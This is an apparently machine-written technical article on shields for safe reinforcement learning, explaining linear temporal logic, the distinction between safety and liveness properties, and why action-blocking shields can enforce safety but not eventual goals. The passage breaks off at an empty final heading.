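# What temporal-logic safety specifications for shields can and cannot express

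## What a shield is and what its guarantee depends on

A shield is a software component that sits between an agent and its environment and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a breach of a formally written rule. The agent is usually a program that has learned its behaviour by trial and error, often a large neural network, and nobody can tell from inspecting it what it will do in every situation. The shield is much simpler. Engineers compute it in advance from the rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond, and they can then prove that the agent and shield together keep the rule, whatever the agent has learned. They normally write the rule in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time, so the proof's value depends heavily on what temporal logic can express and on whether the engineers expressed the right rule in it.

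*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for reactive systems, which are hardware or software that must respond to a stream of inputs without delay. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents.

### Reinforcement learning and the place of the shield

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each time step it observes the state of its environment (such as a delivery drone's position), picks an action (fly north), and receives a reward, which is high when things go well. The environment then moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for picking actions given states. The agent searches for a policy that maximises the expected return, where the return Σ γᵗrₜ is the sum of all future rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count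 for less. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, a reward function, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The safety problem comes from exploration, because an agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them do harm. Designers can penalize harmful outcomes, but a penalty works only after the agent has incurred it a few times. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, their survey in *Communications of the ACM*, that even a fully trained agent acting on the best knowledge it has is not guaranteed to be safe.

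A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. This is easy to set up because several common learning algorithms have "masked" versions that take such a list as an extra input. A post-shield lets safe actions through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. This works even for a finished agent with a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

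When a post-shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the agent receives a reward for an action it didn't choose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected action or assigning it the reward the substitute earned. If the rejected action gets the substitute's reward, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions forever, because in its training data they always turned out fine. Punishment teaches the agent to avoid unsafe actions, but doesn't guarantee that it will avoid all of them. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases.

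Pre-shields and post-shields differ little logically. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert between them. The choices that a post-shield leaves unchanged form the list for a pre-shield, and adding a fixed rule for substituting a safe choice turns a pre-shield into a post-shield.

### Traces and temporal logic

Rules are hard to write in terms of raw states such as camera images, coordinates and motor speeds. The designer therefore first fixes a set of propositions, which are true-or-false statements such as "collision" or "delivered", and a labelling function that maps raw states and actions to the propositions that hold of them. One run of the agent produces a trace, the sequence of its observations and actions. In the logic, each step of the trace is represented only by the set of propositions true at that step.

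Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing traces. Time in LTL runs in discrete steps and has no end. The language has the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and operators that refer to later steps.

| Formula | Holds at a given step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬collision: the drone never collides |
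| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later step | F delivered: the package arrives at some point |
| X φ (next) | φ holds at the next step | X descending: one step from now the drone is descending |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | sealed U delivered: the package stays sealed until delivery, and delivery does happen |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | as for U, except that ψ may never come, and then φ holds forever | grounded W cleared: the drone stays on the ground until it has clearance, forever if need be |

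The last operator is a convenience, since it can be defined from the others. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) defines φ W ψ as (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

Formulas can be nested, and most useful rules are built this way. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example G(r ∨ X g). The inner part, r ∨ X g, holds at a step if r is true at that step or g is true at the next one. The G requires this at every step of the trace, so any step without r must be followed immediately by a step with g.

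Standard shields accept only formulas that describe safety properties, which are properties whose violations can always be detected in some finite beginning of the trace. G ¬collision is a safety property because a collision happens at a definite step, but F delivered is not, because the delivery could still happen later.

### From a formula to a list of allowed actions

The construction starts by turning the formula into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time and enters an error state once the trace breaks the rule. The automaton's states serve as memory, which some rules don't need. Bloem and colleagues use the example of a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The rule that both roads must never have green at once can be checked from the current lights alone. Another rule forbids green to pass from one road to the other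 without an interval of red for both. Whether the farm road may have green then depends on the previous lights, so the automaton needs three ordinary states (highway green, farm road green, both red) besides the error state. Algorithms exist for translating every LTL safety formula into such an automaton.

The environment model, which can also be an automaton, describes which observations can follow which actions. It must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do, though it may allow more. The designer can therefore keep the model small by leaving out whatever doesn't affect the rule, such as the temperature or the drone's destination, and a finite model can cover an environment with infinitely many states. Combining the rule's automaton with the model gives a product, in which each state pairs a state of the rule's automaton with a state of the model.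 In one small example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a valve controller for a water tank, the product had 602 states.

The product becomes a two-player game between the agent and its environment. The agent picks an action, then the environment picks one of the outcomes that the model allows. The agent loses if the play ever enters an unsafe state, one in which the rule is broken. Any probabilities in the model are ignored, so all that matters is whether an outcome is possible. Treating the environment as an opponent accounts for every possible outcome, because a strategy that avoids unsafe states under the environment's worst choices also avoids them under all its other choices.

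To solve the game, the algorithm works backwards from the set of unsafe states, D₀. It forms D₁ by adding every state in which each of the agent's actions has at least one outcome in D₀. It then forms D₂ from D₁ in the same way, and continues until a round adds no new states. The added states are dangerous because the agent, though not yet in an unsafe state, can no longer be sure of avoiding one. The remaining states make up the winning region W. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

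In each state of the winning region W, the shield allows exactly the actions whose every possible outcome is also in W. At least one such action always exists, because otherwise the algorithm would have added the state to the dangerous states. A run that starts in W can therefore stay in W forever. If the starting state is outside W, no shield can give an absolute guarantee for that rule and model, so the designer has to weaken the rule or change the model.

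At run time very little is left to do. The shield keeps track of the current product state and applies the precomputed answer.

### A drone and a wall

The survey by Könighofer and colleagues illustrates the construction with a drone on a grid. Columns 1 to 6 run from west to east and rows A to F from south to north. A wind blows from the southwest, so the drone may land one cell off course. If it flies north from 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p and 5B with probability 1 − p. Entering cell 5A or 5B represents a collision with a building.

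From cell 4A, moving north can take the drone to 5B, and moving east can take it to 5A, or to 5B if the wind interferes. Neither move is sure to keep the drone clear of the building, so 4A is dangerous even though the drone hasn't touched anything there.

A slightly simplified version can be worked out by hand. Suppose the building fills 5A to 5D, everything else is open, and the drone can only fly north or east, the two moves shown in the survey's diagrams. A gust pushes either move to the northeast, so an eastward flight ends one row further north than planned. The backward computation then goes as follows.

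| Round | Cells it adds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4A, 4B, 4C | north and east can both end in the building |
| 2 | 3A, 3B | north and east can both end in 4A, 4B or 4C |
| 3 | 2A | north can end in 3B, east in 3A or 3B |
| 4 | none | from 1A, north leads only to 1B or 2B, both safe |

When the drone is in 1A, four columns away from the building, the shield allows north but blocks east. Moving east can end in 2A, and from there a run of bad wind can carry the drone through 3B and 4C into 5D no matter how it steers. The shield therefore steps in four moves before a possible crash. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff. The controller must brake while everything still looks normal, because braking is too late once the car starts to fall.

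The example also shows that a shield that guarantees absolute safety can block moves that are very unlikely to end in a crash. If gusts came five percent of the time, a drone in 2A that kept flying north would hit the wall only after three gusts in a row, a chance of 1 in 8,000. The shield still blocks the eastward move, because likely and unlikely outcomes count equally in the game.

In a simulated test, Könighofer and colleagues had a drone deliver packages while a second drone moved through the same grid. They modeled the second drone as actively trying to collide with the first. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never violated the rule and learned its task in a fraction of the time that an unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, after many violations. The speed-up makes sense because avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the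 task, and the shield handled it. In a grid world, however, a model can cover everything the other drone could do. The test is therefore good evidence that the construction works as claimed, but it shows hardly anything about how well such models fit real airspace.

### The guarantee is a conditional

A shield guarantees that a run starting in the winning region never violates the formula, provided that the environment behaves only in ways the model allows and that the labels are right at every step. Könighofer and colleagues state the first condition in the summary box at the start of their survey, where they write that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model".

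In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the first "if" is part of the mathematics. If the environment does something the model rules out, their game awards the win to the agent's side. This is reasonable, because a controller can only be expected to work in environments that fit its designers' description. But the proof therefore guarantees nothing after the environment departs from the model. Strictly speaking, they prove that the rule's automaton can reach its error state only after the model's automaton has reached its own.

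The same qualification applies to minimal interference, the other property they prove. A shield interferes minimally if it blocks an action only when allowing it could make a violation unavoidable. The proof shows that for any action the shield blocks, there is an environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which the action would create a non-zero probability of violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The shield cannot distinguish that environment from the actual one, so it has to block the action. The proof does not imply that the action was risky in the actual environment. A coarse model admits many possible environments, and the shield guards against all of them, so it may block harmless actions and still count as minimally interfering.

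People or other software supply the formula, the model and the labels. The model comes either from engineers who know the environment or from a learning procedure. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remark that most shielding methods take the safety-relevant dynamics as known, a requirement "seldom met in practice". They instead estimate the dynamics from sampled data, which makes the guarantee one that holds with high confidence. The labels typically come from sensors and the programs that interpret them. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

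The construction does not check any of these inputs against the world. If the formula mentions buildings but not people, the construction still produces a shield with a correct proof, but the drone may fly into people. Engineers can test the model against measurements, and the labels against a human's judgement of the same images. They have no comparable test for the formula, because it can be wrong only by failing to match what its writers wanted, and the writers may never have put that into words anywhere else.

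## Safety, liveness and fairness as kinds of property

Standard shields accept only safety properties, so a designer has to know which rules qualify. A rule is a safety property if every violation shows within finitely many steps, which differs from the everyday meaning of "safety". "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, even though it sounds like a goal, because any violation is clear once the 30 minutes have passed. "Whenever the drone enters a restricted zone, it eventually leaves" sounds like a precaution but is not a safety property, because a drone that is still in the zone after any finite number of steps could leave later.

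### The two definitions

Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" in 1977, for proofs about programs that run several processes at once. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that are now standard.

They treat a property as the set of infinite traces that satisfy it. If a run ends, they make its trace infinite by repeating the final state forever. Here, P stands for a property, and αβ for the trace made of the finite sequence α followed by the infinite sequence β.

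- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if for every finite sequence α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) use the term "bad prefix" for the beginning of an execution that violates a property however it continues. Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix. For G ¬collision, this is any beginning that contains a collision. A liveness property such as F delivered has no bad prefixes, because delivery could always still happen later.

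"Could" here means logically could, because the definitions range over all sequences of labels, including physically impossible ones. If the package has burned, F delivered can no longer be physically satisfied, but the trace so far is not a bad prefix, because some sequence of labels continues it with a delivery.

The definitions put few limits on what counts as bad or good. The bad thing has to occur at an identifiable point, but it needn't be harmful in itself. Kupferman and Vardi give the example of the property that contains only two traces, 0 forever and 1 forever. This is a safety property, where the bad thing is the first change of digit. The good thing needn't occur at an identifiable point. If a process has to make progress infinitely often, the good thing is an infinite collection of events.

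Alpern and Schneider admit that nobody can prove such definitions correct, since "good thing" has no exact meaning. They defend the definition of liveness by arguing that a wider one would include properties with bad prefixes, which are partly prohibitions, while narrower ones exclude clear cases. One narrower definition requires that any trace satisfying the property still satisfy it after any finite sequence is added to the front. This is too narrow because it excludes "every request eventually gets an answer", a textbook example of liveness. A trace without requests or answers satisfies that rule, but the same trace with a single request added to the front does not.

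### Closed and dense sets

The definitions also have a geometrical reading, which Alpern and Schneider credit to Gordon Plotkin. Two traces are close if they agree on a long beginning. A trace t is a limit of a set of traces if, for every number n, the set contains a trace that agrees with t for the first n steps. Safety properties are exactly the closed sets, which contain all their limits. Liveness properties are exactly the dense sets, which contain traces arbitrarily close to every trace.

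F delivered isn't closed. If the package first arrives at step 10 in one trace, step 1,000 in the next, step 100,000 in the third, and so on, every trace satisfies the formula. But the traces converge to the one in which the package never arrives, which violates it.

Joining safety rules with "and" or "or" gives another safety rule, because intersections and finite unions of closed sets are closed. Infinite unions may not be closed. For example, "delivered by step n" is a safety property for each n, but the union over all n is F delivered, which is not. Negation doesn't preserve safety either, since the negation of G ¬collision is F collision. A rule that excludes any trace cannot be both a safety and a liveness property, because the only set that is both closed and dense is the set of all traces.

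Two liveness properties can be impossible to satisfy together, even though each can still be satisfied after any finite beginning. For example, F G on (from some step onwards, the lamp stays on) and F G ¬on (from some step onwards, it stays off) are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both.

### How every property splits in two

Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) discusses the formula a ∧ F ¬a, which requires a to hold at the first step and to fail at some later one. If a is false at the first step, that step is a bad prefix, so the formula doesn't express liveness. If a holds forever, the trace violates the formula but has no bad prefix, so the formula doesn't express safety either. Alpern and Schneider proved that every such rule combines a safety property with a liveness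 property.

**Theorem.** Every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The proof constructs both. Let cl(P), the closure of P, be the set of traces that have no bad prefix for P. It includes P and is a safety property, because any trace outside cl(P) has a bad prefix for P, and every trace with that prefix is also outside cl(P).

Let L be the set of traces that either satisfy P or have a bad prefix for P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α satisfies P, that continuation is in L. Otherwise, α is a bad prefix for P, so all its continuations are in L.

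Finally, a trace in both cl(P) and L has no bad prefix, so it can be in L only by satisfying P. The intersection is therefore exactly P.

The formula p U q shows the theorem at work. Take the earlier example "sealed U delivered". A trace can violate it in two ways. The package may be open before it has arrived, and the first step at which it is neither sealed nor delivered completes a bad prefix. Or the package may stay sealed forever without arriving, and then there is no bad prefix. Adding the traces of the latter sort to p U q gives its closure, p W q. All that is missing is the delivery itself, so

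p U q = (p W q) ∧ F q.

F q differs slightly from the L of the proof. If the seal breaks and the package never arrives, the trace belongs to L, because it has a bad prefix, but it doesn't satisfy F q. Either set can serve as the liveness half, since p W q already excludes that trace. The safety half, cl(P), is the smallest safety property that contains P, so a designer who can enforce only safety and replaces "sealed U delivered" with "sealed W delivered" keeps every safety requirement that the original rule implied and loses only the guarantee of delivery.

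Some researchers had counted p U q as pure liveness. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, reject this because a failure of p before q is a bad thing. They also show how to split an automaton into a safety half and a liveness half. A Büchi automaton reads an infinite trace and accepts it if it passes through certain marked states infinitely often. A deterministic one can reject a trace either because it has no transition for the next step or because it eventually visits only unmarked states. They get the safety half by deleting the states from which no marked state is reachable and marking all the others. Only missing transitions can then cause a rejection, and they correspond to the error state of the safety automaton behind a shield. They get the liveness half by making the same deletions but redirecting every missing transition to a new marked state that the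 automaton never leaves. In their example, the rule that a program finishes with a correct result splits into "it never finishes with a wrong result" and "it finishes".

The 1985 paper also proves a second theorem, which is a reason not to read too much into the first: if there are at least two states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. For G ¬collision and two different states a and b, one of these properties is "no collision ever, or the trace ends in a forever", and the other is the same with b in place of a. Both are liveness properties because any finite beginning can be continued to satisfy either one, by staying in a or in b from then on. No trace ends in both a and b forever, so only traces without a collision satisfy both properties. A list of rules can therefore impose a strict prohibition even if each rule alone is a liveness property.

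### Rules that look alike

The following table sets out some pairs that people often confuse. One step lasts one second, and Xⁿ stands for n nested X operators.

| Rule | Formula | Kind | Shortest bad prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank never overflows | G ¬overflow | safety, invariant | one step with an overflow |
| A valve once opened stays open three seconds | G((¬open ∧ X open) → (X²open ∧ X³open)) | safety | closed, open, closed |
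| Every request gets an answer within five steps | G(request → (answer ∨ X answer ∨ … ∨ X⁵answer)) | safety | a request and no answer then or in the next five steps |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | G(request → F answer) | liveness | none |
| The drone returns to base again and again | G F base | liveness, fairness | none |
| From some point on, the drone stays at base | F G base | liveness | none |

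*Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* (Sistla, 1994) defines an invariant as a property of the form G f, where f contains no temporal operators. Checking an invariant requires no memory, but checking the valve rule or the traffic-light rule about an interval of red does. The valve rule's automaton needs four ordinary states (closed, and open for one, two, or at least three seconds) and enters the error state if the valve closes too early. Once a designer combines this automaton with the environment model, the rule becomes the invariant G ¬error. A shield therefore needs more states to enforce richer safety properties, but it provides the same guarantee.

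The valve rule is also more sensitive to missing data. Sistla identifies a class of strong safety properties, which still hold of a satisfying trace when any steps except the first are deleted. This is true of invariants, so gaps in a log never make a tank that stayed within its limits appear to have overflowed. But if the valve was open for exactly three steps and the log misses one of them, the log shows a violation that never happened. Sistla proves that the strong safety properties expressible in LTL are exactly those expressible by formulas whose only temporal operator is G, with no negation applied to a G.

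A rule that requires an answer by a deadline differs in kind from one that requires an answer eventually, however long the deadline is. If the deadline is a million steps, a million steps of silence after a request prove a violation. Without a deadline, no amount of silence proves a violation, because the system could still answer later. Könighofer and colleagues class "answered within five time units" as safety and eventual arrival at a destination as liveness. Designers can add a deadline to a goal to turn it into a rule that a shield accepts, though the automaton then needs a counter that reaches as far as the deadline.

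Rules such as G F base are called fairness properties. The word has nothing to do with equal treatment of groups of people. It comes from the problem of sharing a processor among several programs, each of which should get its turn again and again. Fairness is often conditional. Sistla's example is a channel that carries messages:

- Strong fairness, G F send → G F receive: if sending happens infinitely often, so does receiving.
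- Weak fairness, F G send → G F receive: if sending goes on without a break from some step onwards, receiving happens infinitely often.

If messages are sent at every other step and none ever arrives, the trace violates strong fairness but satisfies weak fairness, because the sending keeps stopping. Sistla defines a fairness property in general as one that stays true or false of a trace when a finite beginning is added or removed. No finite record can be evidence for or against such a property.

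F G base also meets Sistla's definition, although it requires more than G F base. A drone that alternates forever between a minute at base and a minute in the air satisfies G F base but not F G base. No single departure proves a violation of F G base, because the drone may still return for good, whereas one departure is enough to violate G base ("always at base"). F G base would become a safety property if it specified the step from which the drone had to stay at base.

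Assuming that the environment is fair doesn't help to establish a safety property. Sistla notes that all fair executions of a program satisfy a safety property if and only if all its executions do. For example, suppose the designer assumes that the wind around the drone near the wall in the previous section dies down infinitely often. Three gusts in a row can still push the drone from cell 2A into the building before the wind dies down. This fair trace has the same bad prefix as an unfair trace in which the wind never dies down, so the shield has to block the same moves with or without the assumption.

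### The agent that does nothing

Alpern and Schneider remark that a safety property can never require something to happen sometime, as opposed to always. An agent that does nothing can therefore satisfy many safety rules. A drone that stays on its landing pad doesn't collide with buildings, enter restricted zones or exceed the speed limit. It also satisfies "sealed W delivered", as long as nobody else opens the package.

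The same drone breaks the rule "reach the target within 30 minutes", which Könighofer and colleagues list as a safety property. This is consistent with the remark, because "sometime" there means at some point, with no deadline. The 30-minute rule is equivalent to requiring that, at every step, either the drone has already reached the target or the 30 minutes are not yet over. The bad thing is that the thirtieth minute ends without an arrival, which happens if the drone stays idle.

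A safety property can forbid staying idle. Deadlock freedom, which Alpern and Schneider also count as safety, forbids all processes from waiting for each other forever. In a physical environment, idleness can break even a simple invariant. If water runs into a tank and the controller never touches the valve, the tank overflows. Inaction is a safe default only when the rules forbid nothing but effects of the agent's own actions and the environment cannot produce the forbidden outcome by itself.

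### Episodes with a fixed last step

Liveness assumes that there is always a later step at which the good thing could happen. Reinforcement learning, however, often uses episodes of fixed length. If every episode ends at step N, its trace can be extended by repeating the final state forever, as Alpern and Schneider do. An episode that ends without a delivery then has only one continuation, in which no delivery ever happens. Relative to the traces that can occur, the whole episode is therefore a bad prefix for F delivered.

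The argument works for any property. The first N steps determine the rest of the trace, so every violation shows by step N, and every property is a safety property relative to these traces. Liveness becomes trivial, because a liveness property is one that every beginning can still satisfy. A full episode has only one continuation, so the property must contain every episode and excludes nothing. F delivered means "delivered by step N". G F base and F G base, which differ on infinite traces in general, both mean "at base at the last step".

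A designer can therefore treat a goal as a safety rule in this setting. The shield must track how many steps are left, which can multiply the number of states in its game by about N. Its winning region consists of the states from which the agent can force a delivery in the remaining time, whatever the modelled environment does. If the model allows wind that can always blow the drone back, the starting state is outside the region, so the designer gets no shield.

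It also matters whether the task actually ends at the last step. Könighofer and colleagues mention mission time and expected battery life as natural horizons, and a drone with an empty battery can make no later delivery. A training episode may instead stop at step 1,000 to save computing time. The deployed drone will keep flying, so for it "delivered by step 1,000" is a new and stricter rule than F delivered. The cut also distorts rules that have their own deadlines. If a request comes two steps before the end and the answer is due within five, repeating the final state counts the missing answer as a violation even though it was not yet due. Designers have to decide separately how to count such unfinished cases.

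None of this applies if the agent decides when the episode ends. It can then put off the end forever and, as before, an endless trace without a delivery has no bad prefix.

### Recognising a safety formula

A formula that contains F can still express a safety property, so looking for an F is not a reliable test. For example, G(F takeoff → sealed) requires the cargo door to be sealed at every step that has a takeoff at or after it. This is a safety property because a takeoff at or after an unsealed step proves a violation. The implication negates its left side, and "not eventually" means "always not", so the formula is equivalent to G(G ¬takeoff ∨ sealed), which contains no F.

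A better test starts by rewriting the formula so that negation applies only to propositions. If the only temporal operators left are X, G and W, the formula expresses a safety property. Sistla proves this by showing that formulas without temporal operators are safe and that combining safe formulas with ∧, ∨, X, G or W gives safe formulas. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) uses the corresponding fragment, without the until operator, under the name Safety LTL. The test takes a single pass through the formula, so a designer can write every rule in the fragment and be sure that each one is a safety property.

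Failing the test proves nothing, because a formula outside the fragment may be equivalent to one inside it. Kupferman and Vardi give an extreme example:

[G(q ∨ F G p) ∧ G(r ∨ F G ¬p)] ∨ G q ∨ G r

The formula is equivalent to G q ∨ G r, which is a safety property, although its several F operators make it look like a mixture of goals. If q fails at some step and r fails at some step, the part in square brackets requires p to hold forever from some point on and also to fail forever from some point on, which is impossible. So the formula is true only if q always holds or r always holds.

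A complete test has to look at the meaning of the formula. The algorithm, which Kupferman and Vardi restate from Sistla, builds the closure from the decomposition theorem and compares it with the original:

1. Translate the formula ψ into a Büchi automaton. It can be exponentially larger than ψ.
2. Delete the states from which the automaton cannot accept anything, and mark all the remaining ones. The new automaton accepts exactly the traces that have no bad prefix for ψ.
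3. Use a model checker, a program that tests whether all runs of a system satisfy a formula, to find out whether every trace that the new automaton accepts satisfies ψ. If so, ψ is equal to its closure and therefore expresses a safety property.

Sistla shows that deciding whether an LTL formula is a safety formula is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable with polynomial memory. The known methods can take exponential time. The hardness proof takes any formula f and a proposition Q that doesn't occur in it, and shows that f ∨ F Q is a safety formula if and only if f is true of every trace. If f is true of every trace, so is the disjunction, which is then a safety formula because it excludes nothing. If f fails on some trace, it still fails when Q is made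 false throughout that trace. The resulting trace violates the disjunction, but Q could still become true after any beginning, so there is no bad prefix. An algorithm that recognises safety formulas can therefore also recognise logical truths of LTL, a problem already known to be PSPACE-hard. For liveness, Sistla gives an algorithm that takes doubly exponential time.

Building the automaton can be harder than recognising the formula. Kupferman and Vardi prove that an automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes of a safety formula of length n can need doubly exponentially many states, between 2^(2^Ω(√n)) and 2^(2^O(n)). In their hard cases, a block of k binary digits appears after a marker, and whether the trace is still acceptable depends on whether the same block appeared before the marker. The automaton's states must record which of the 2^k possible blocks have appeared, so it must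 distinguish 2^(2^k) cases.

They expect few natural rules to be so demanding, and suggest a smaller automaton for ordinary use. It accepts only "informative" bad prefixes, which contain all the steps needed to show why the formula fails. In G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), for example, X q ∧ X ¬q is contradictory, so a single step without p is already a bad prefix. The smaller automaton reports the violation one step later, after checking q and ¬q against the next step. It eventually detects every violation of a formula in the syntactic fragment, because each such violation has an informative bad prefix.

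A late report does no harm in the construction of a shield, though it would be a serious fault in an alarm. After the step without p, every continuation leads to the error state, so the backward computation marks the intermediate state as dangerous. But the shield does need a deterministic automaton, because it has to track the rule's exact state at each step. Making Kupferman and Vardi's smaller automaton deterministic can bring back the second exponential.

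## Why blocking actions can guarantee safety but not liveness

The backward computation that produces a shield starts from the states that break the rule. A liveness property has no such states, because no finite beginning of a trace can break it. A better algorithm wouldn't remove this limit, because a mechanism that only blocks actions, and only when it has to, cannot guarantee that the agent ever reaches a goal.

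### The argument from finite observation

Suppose a designer wants a shield for F delivered. The argument that no minimally interfering shield can guarantee this has four premises:

1. When the shield decides about an action, only a finite beginning of the trace exists, and the shield has no information about what the agent will do later.
2. No finite beginning of a trace violates a liveness property.
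3. A minimally interfering shield blocks an action only if allowing it could make a violation unavoidable.
4. If the agent can still force a delivery after an action, then allowing that action does not make a violation unavoidable.

Blocking an action is therefore never justified if delivery is still possible afterward. A drone can circle its target forever by taking only such actions. The shield allows each one, even though the whole trace violates F delivered.

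The second premise holds by definition, but the environment model rules out many continuations that the definition counts as possible. If the model includes a battery, some beginnings leave the drone with too little charge to reach the target. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the shield can then block the actions that would waste the charge. This enforces the rule "a delivery always remains possible", which is a safety property relative to the model because the agent breaks it at a definite step, when it leaves the winning region. The shield keeps the drone from running its battery flat, but the drone can still fly back and forth between the charging station and the next cell without ever making a delivery.

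The first premise depends on treating the agent as a black box. If the designer had a fixed agent's complete program, analyzing it might show whether the agent would ever deliver. Shields don't rely on such an analysis because they have to work for large neural networks that are still learning. The third premise is a design choice, and the main objection to the argument is to this premise.

According to Könighofer and colleagues, whenever a shield intervenes to enforce a liveness property, it may be intervening too early, because the agent might have met the goal on its own later.

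### Stay or go

The smallest example has two states, *start* and *goal*, and no environment that could interfere. In *start*, the agent can stay or go, and going takes it to *goal* permanently. The objective is F goal.

The strategy "stay n times, then go" wins for every n. Suppose a filter allows an action whenever some winning strategy allows it. After k stays, the strategy with n = k + 1 still allows another stay, so the filter never blocks an agent that stays forever. Every finite prefix of that agent's trace is also a prefix of a winning trace, but the infinite trace loses. In the geometric terms of the previous section, the winning traces converge to a limit outside the set of winning traces.

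The designer could instead make the filter block any stay after the tenth. The agent then has to go, so the filter guarantees the goal, but it also excludes the strategy of staying eleven times and then going, which would also reach the goal. Raising the limit to eleven allows that strategy but still excludes staying twelve times. Any limit can be raised to give the agent more freedom, but removing it removes the guarantee, so there is no most permissive filter for F goal.

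Any filter that guarantees F goal on every trace of a finite model implicitly imposes a deadline. The plays that the filter permits and that have not yet reached the goal form a tree with finitely many branches at each point. If the tree contained arbitrarily long plays, then by König's lemma it would also contain an infinite one, and the filter would be permitting a play that never reaches the goal. So the plays in the tree have a maximum length, and the filter enforces "goal by step N" for some N, which is a safety property. For a repeated goal such as G F base, the deadline restarts after each return, and a filter may lengthen it each time, but some deadline always applies.

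### Most permissive strategies

Allowing every action that some winning strategy allows works for safety, although it fails for F goal. Suppose the agent is in a state of the winning region W and some winning strategy allows action a there. Every possible outcome of a must also lie in W, because that strategy wins from each of them. The agent can therefore take a and switch to a different winning strategy at each later step without leaving W. No state in W is unsafe, so no finite beginning of the play breaks the rule. Every violation of a safety property shows in some finite beginning, so the infinite play keeps the rule too.

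Only the last step of this reasoning fails for stay-or-go. An agent that stays forever also remains in its winning region, and no finite prefix of its trace breaks the rule. But because the rule is a liveness property, this doesn't prove that the infinite trace satisfies it.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, define the most permissive shield as the one that allows the largest set of actions in each state. They recall that for a safety property this shield is unique and is the union of all shields for that property. It needs no memory beyond the current state of the game. The designer of a safety shield therefore does not have to decide how much freedom to leave the agent, because the formula and the model determine this.

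*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proves that if a parity game has a winning strategy that allows every play the other winning strategies allow, the game is essentially a safety game. In a parity game, each state carries a number, and the agent wins an infinite play if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Any LTL objective can take this form.

The proof generalizes stay-or-go. Suppose a game has such a largest strategy, and some infinite path P never leaves the winning region but loses. For each finite beginning u of P, some winning strategy follows u and then switches to a strategy that wins from where u ends. The largest strategy has to allow all these plays, so it allows every finite beginning of P. A strategy that allows every finite beginning of a path also allows the path itself, so the largest strategy allows P, which is a contradiction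 because P loses. Every path inside the winning region must therefore win, so the agent only has to stay in that region.

Under the theorem, whether a goal has a most permissive shield depends on both the formula and the model. If the battery in the drone's model runs down and cannot be recharged, the agent cannot put the delivery off forever, so every path that stays inside the winning region for F delivered ends in a delivery. The goal then has a most permissive shield, as it does in an episode of fixed length.

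Bernet and colleagues propose a substitute for cases where no largest strategy exists. They call a strategy permissive if it allows every play that some memoryless winning strategy allows, and they show that a permissive strategy always exists. Their construction counts visits to states with odd numbers and treats a counter overflow as the bad event, which again turns the liveness objective into a bounded one. Permissiveness can be a weak requirement. In stay-or-go, the only memoryless winning strategy is to go at once, so a filter that never allows staying already counts as permissive.

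*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) instead scores a strategy by the average number or weight of the moves it blocks. This ranks strategies meaningfully in games where blocking goes on indefinitely. In stay-or-go, though, all the limits get the same score, because one blocked move adds nothing to a long-run average.

A third approach describes infinitely many winning strategies at once, though not necessarily all of them, without choosing among them. In *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) compute "templates", which are sets of conditions on the agent's moves. For a safety objective, a list of forbidden moves is enough, and the template covers every winning strategy. For an objective such as G F goal, the template also requires that if the agent is in certain states infinitely often,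 it takes one of certain moves infinitely often. In stay-or-go, this means an agent that is in *start* infinitely often must go infinitely often, which excludes only the agent that stays forever. This helps an engineer who can design a controller to meet the condition, but it doesn't help a filter, because the condition is itself a liveness property and no single move violates it.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

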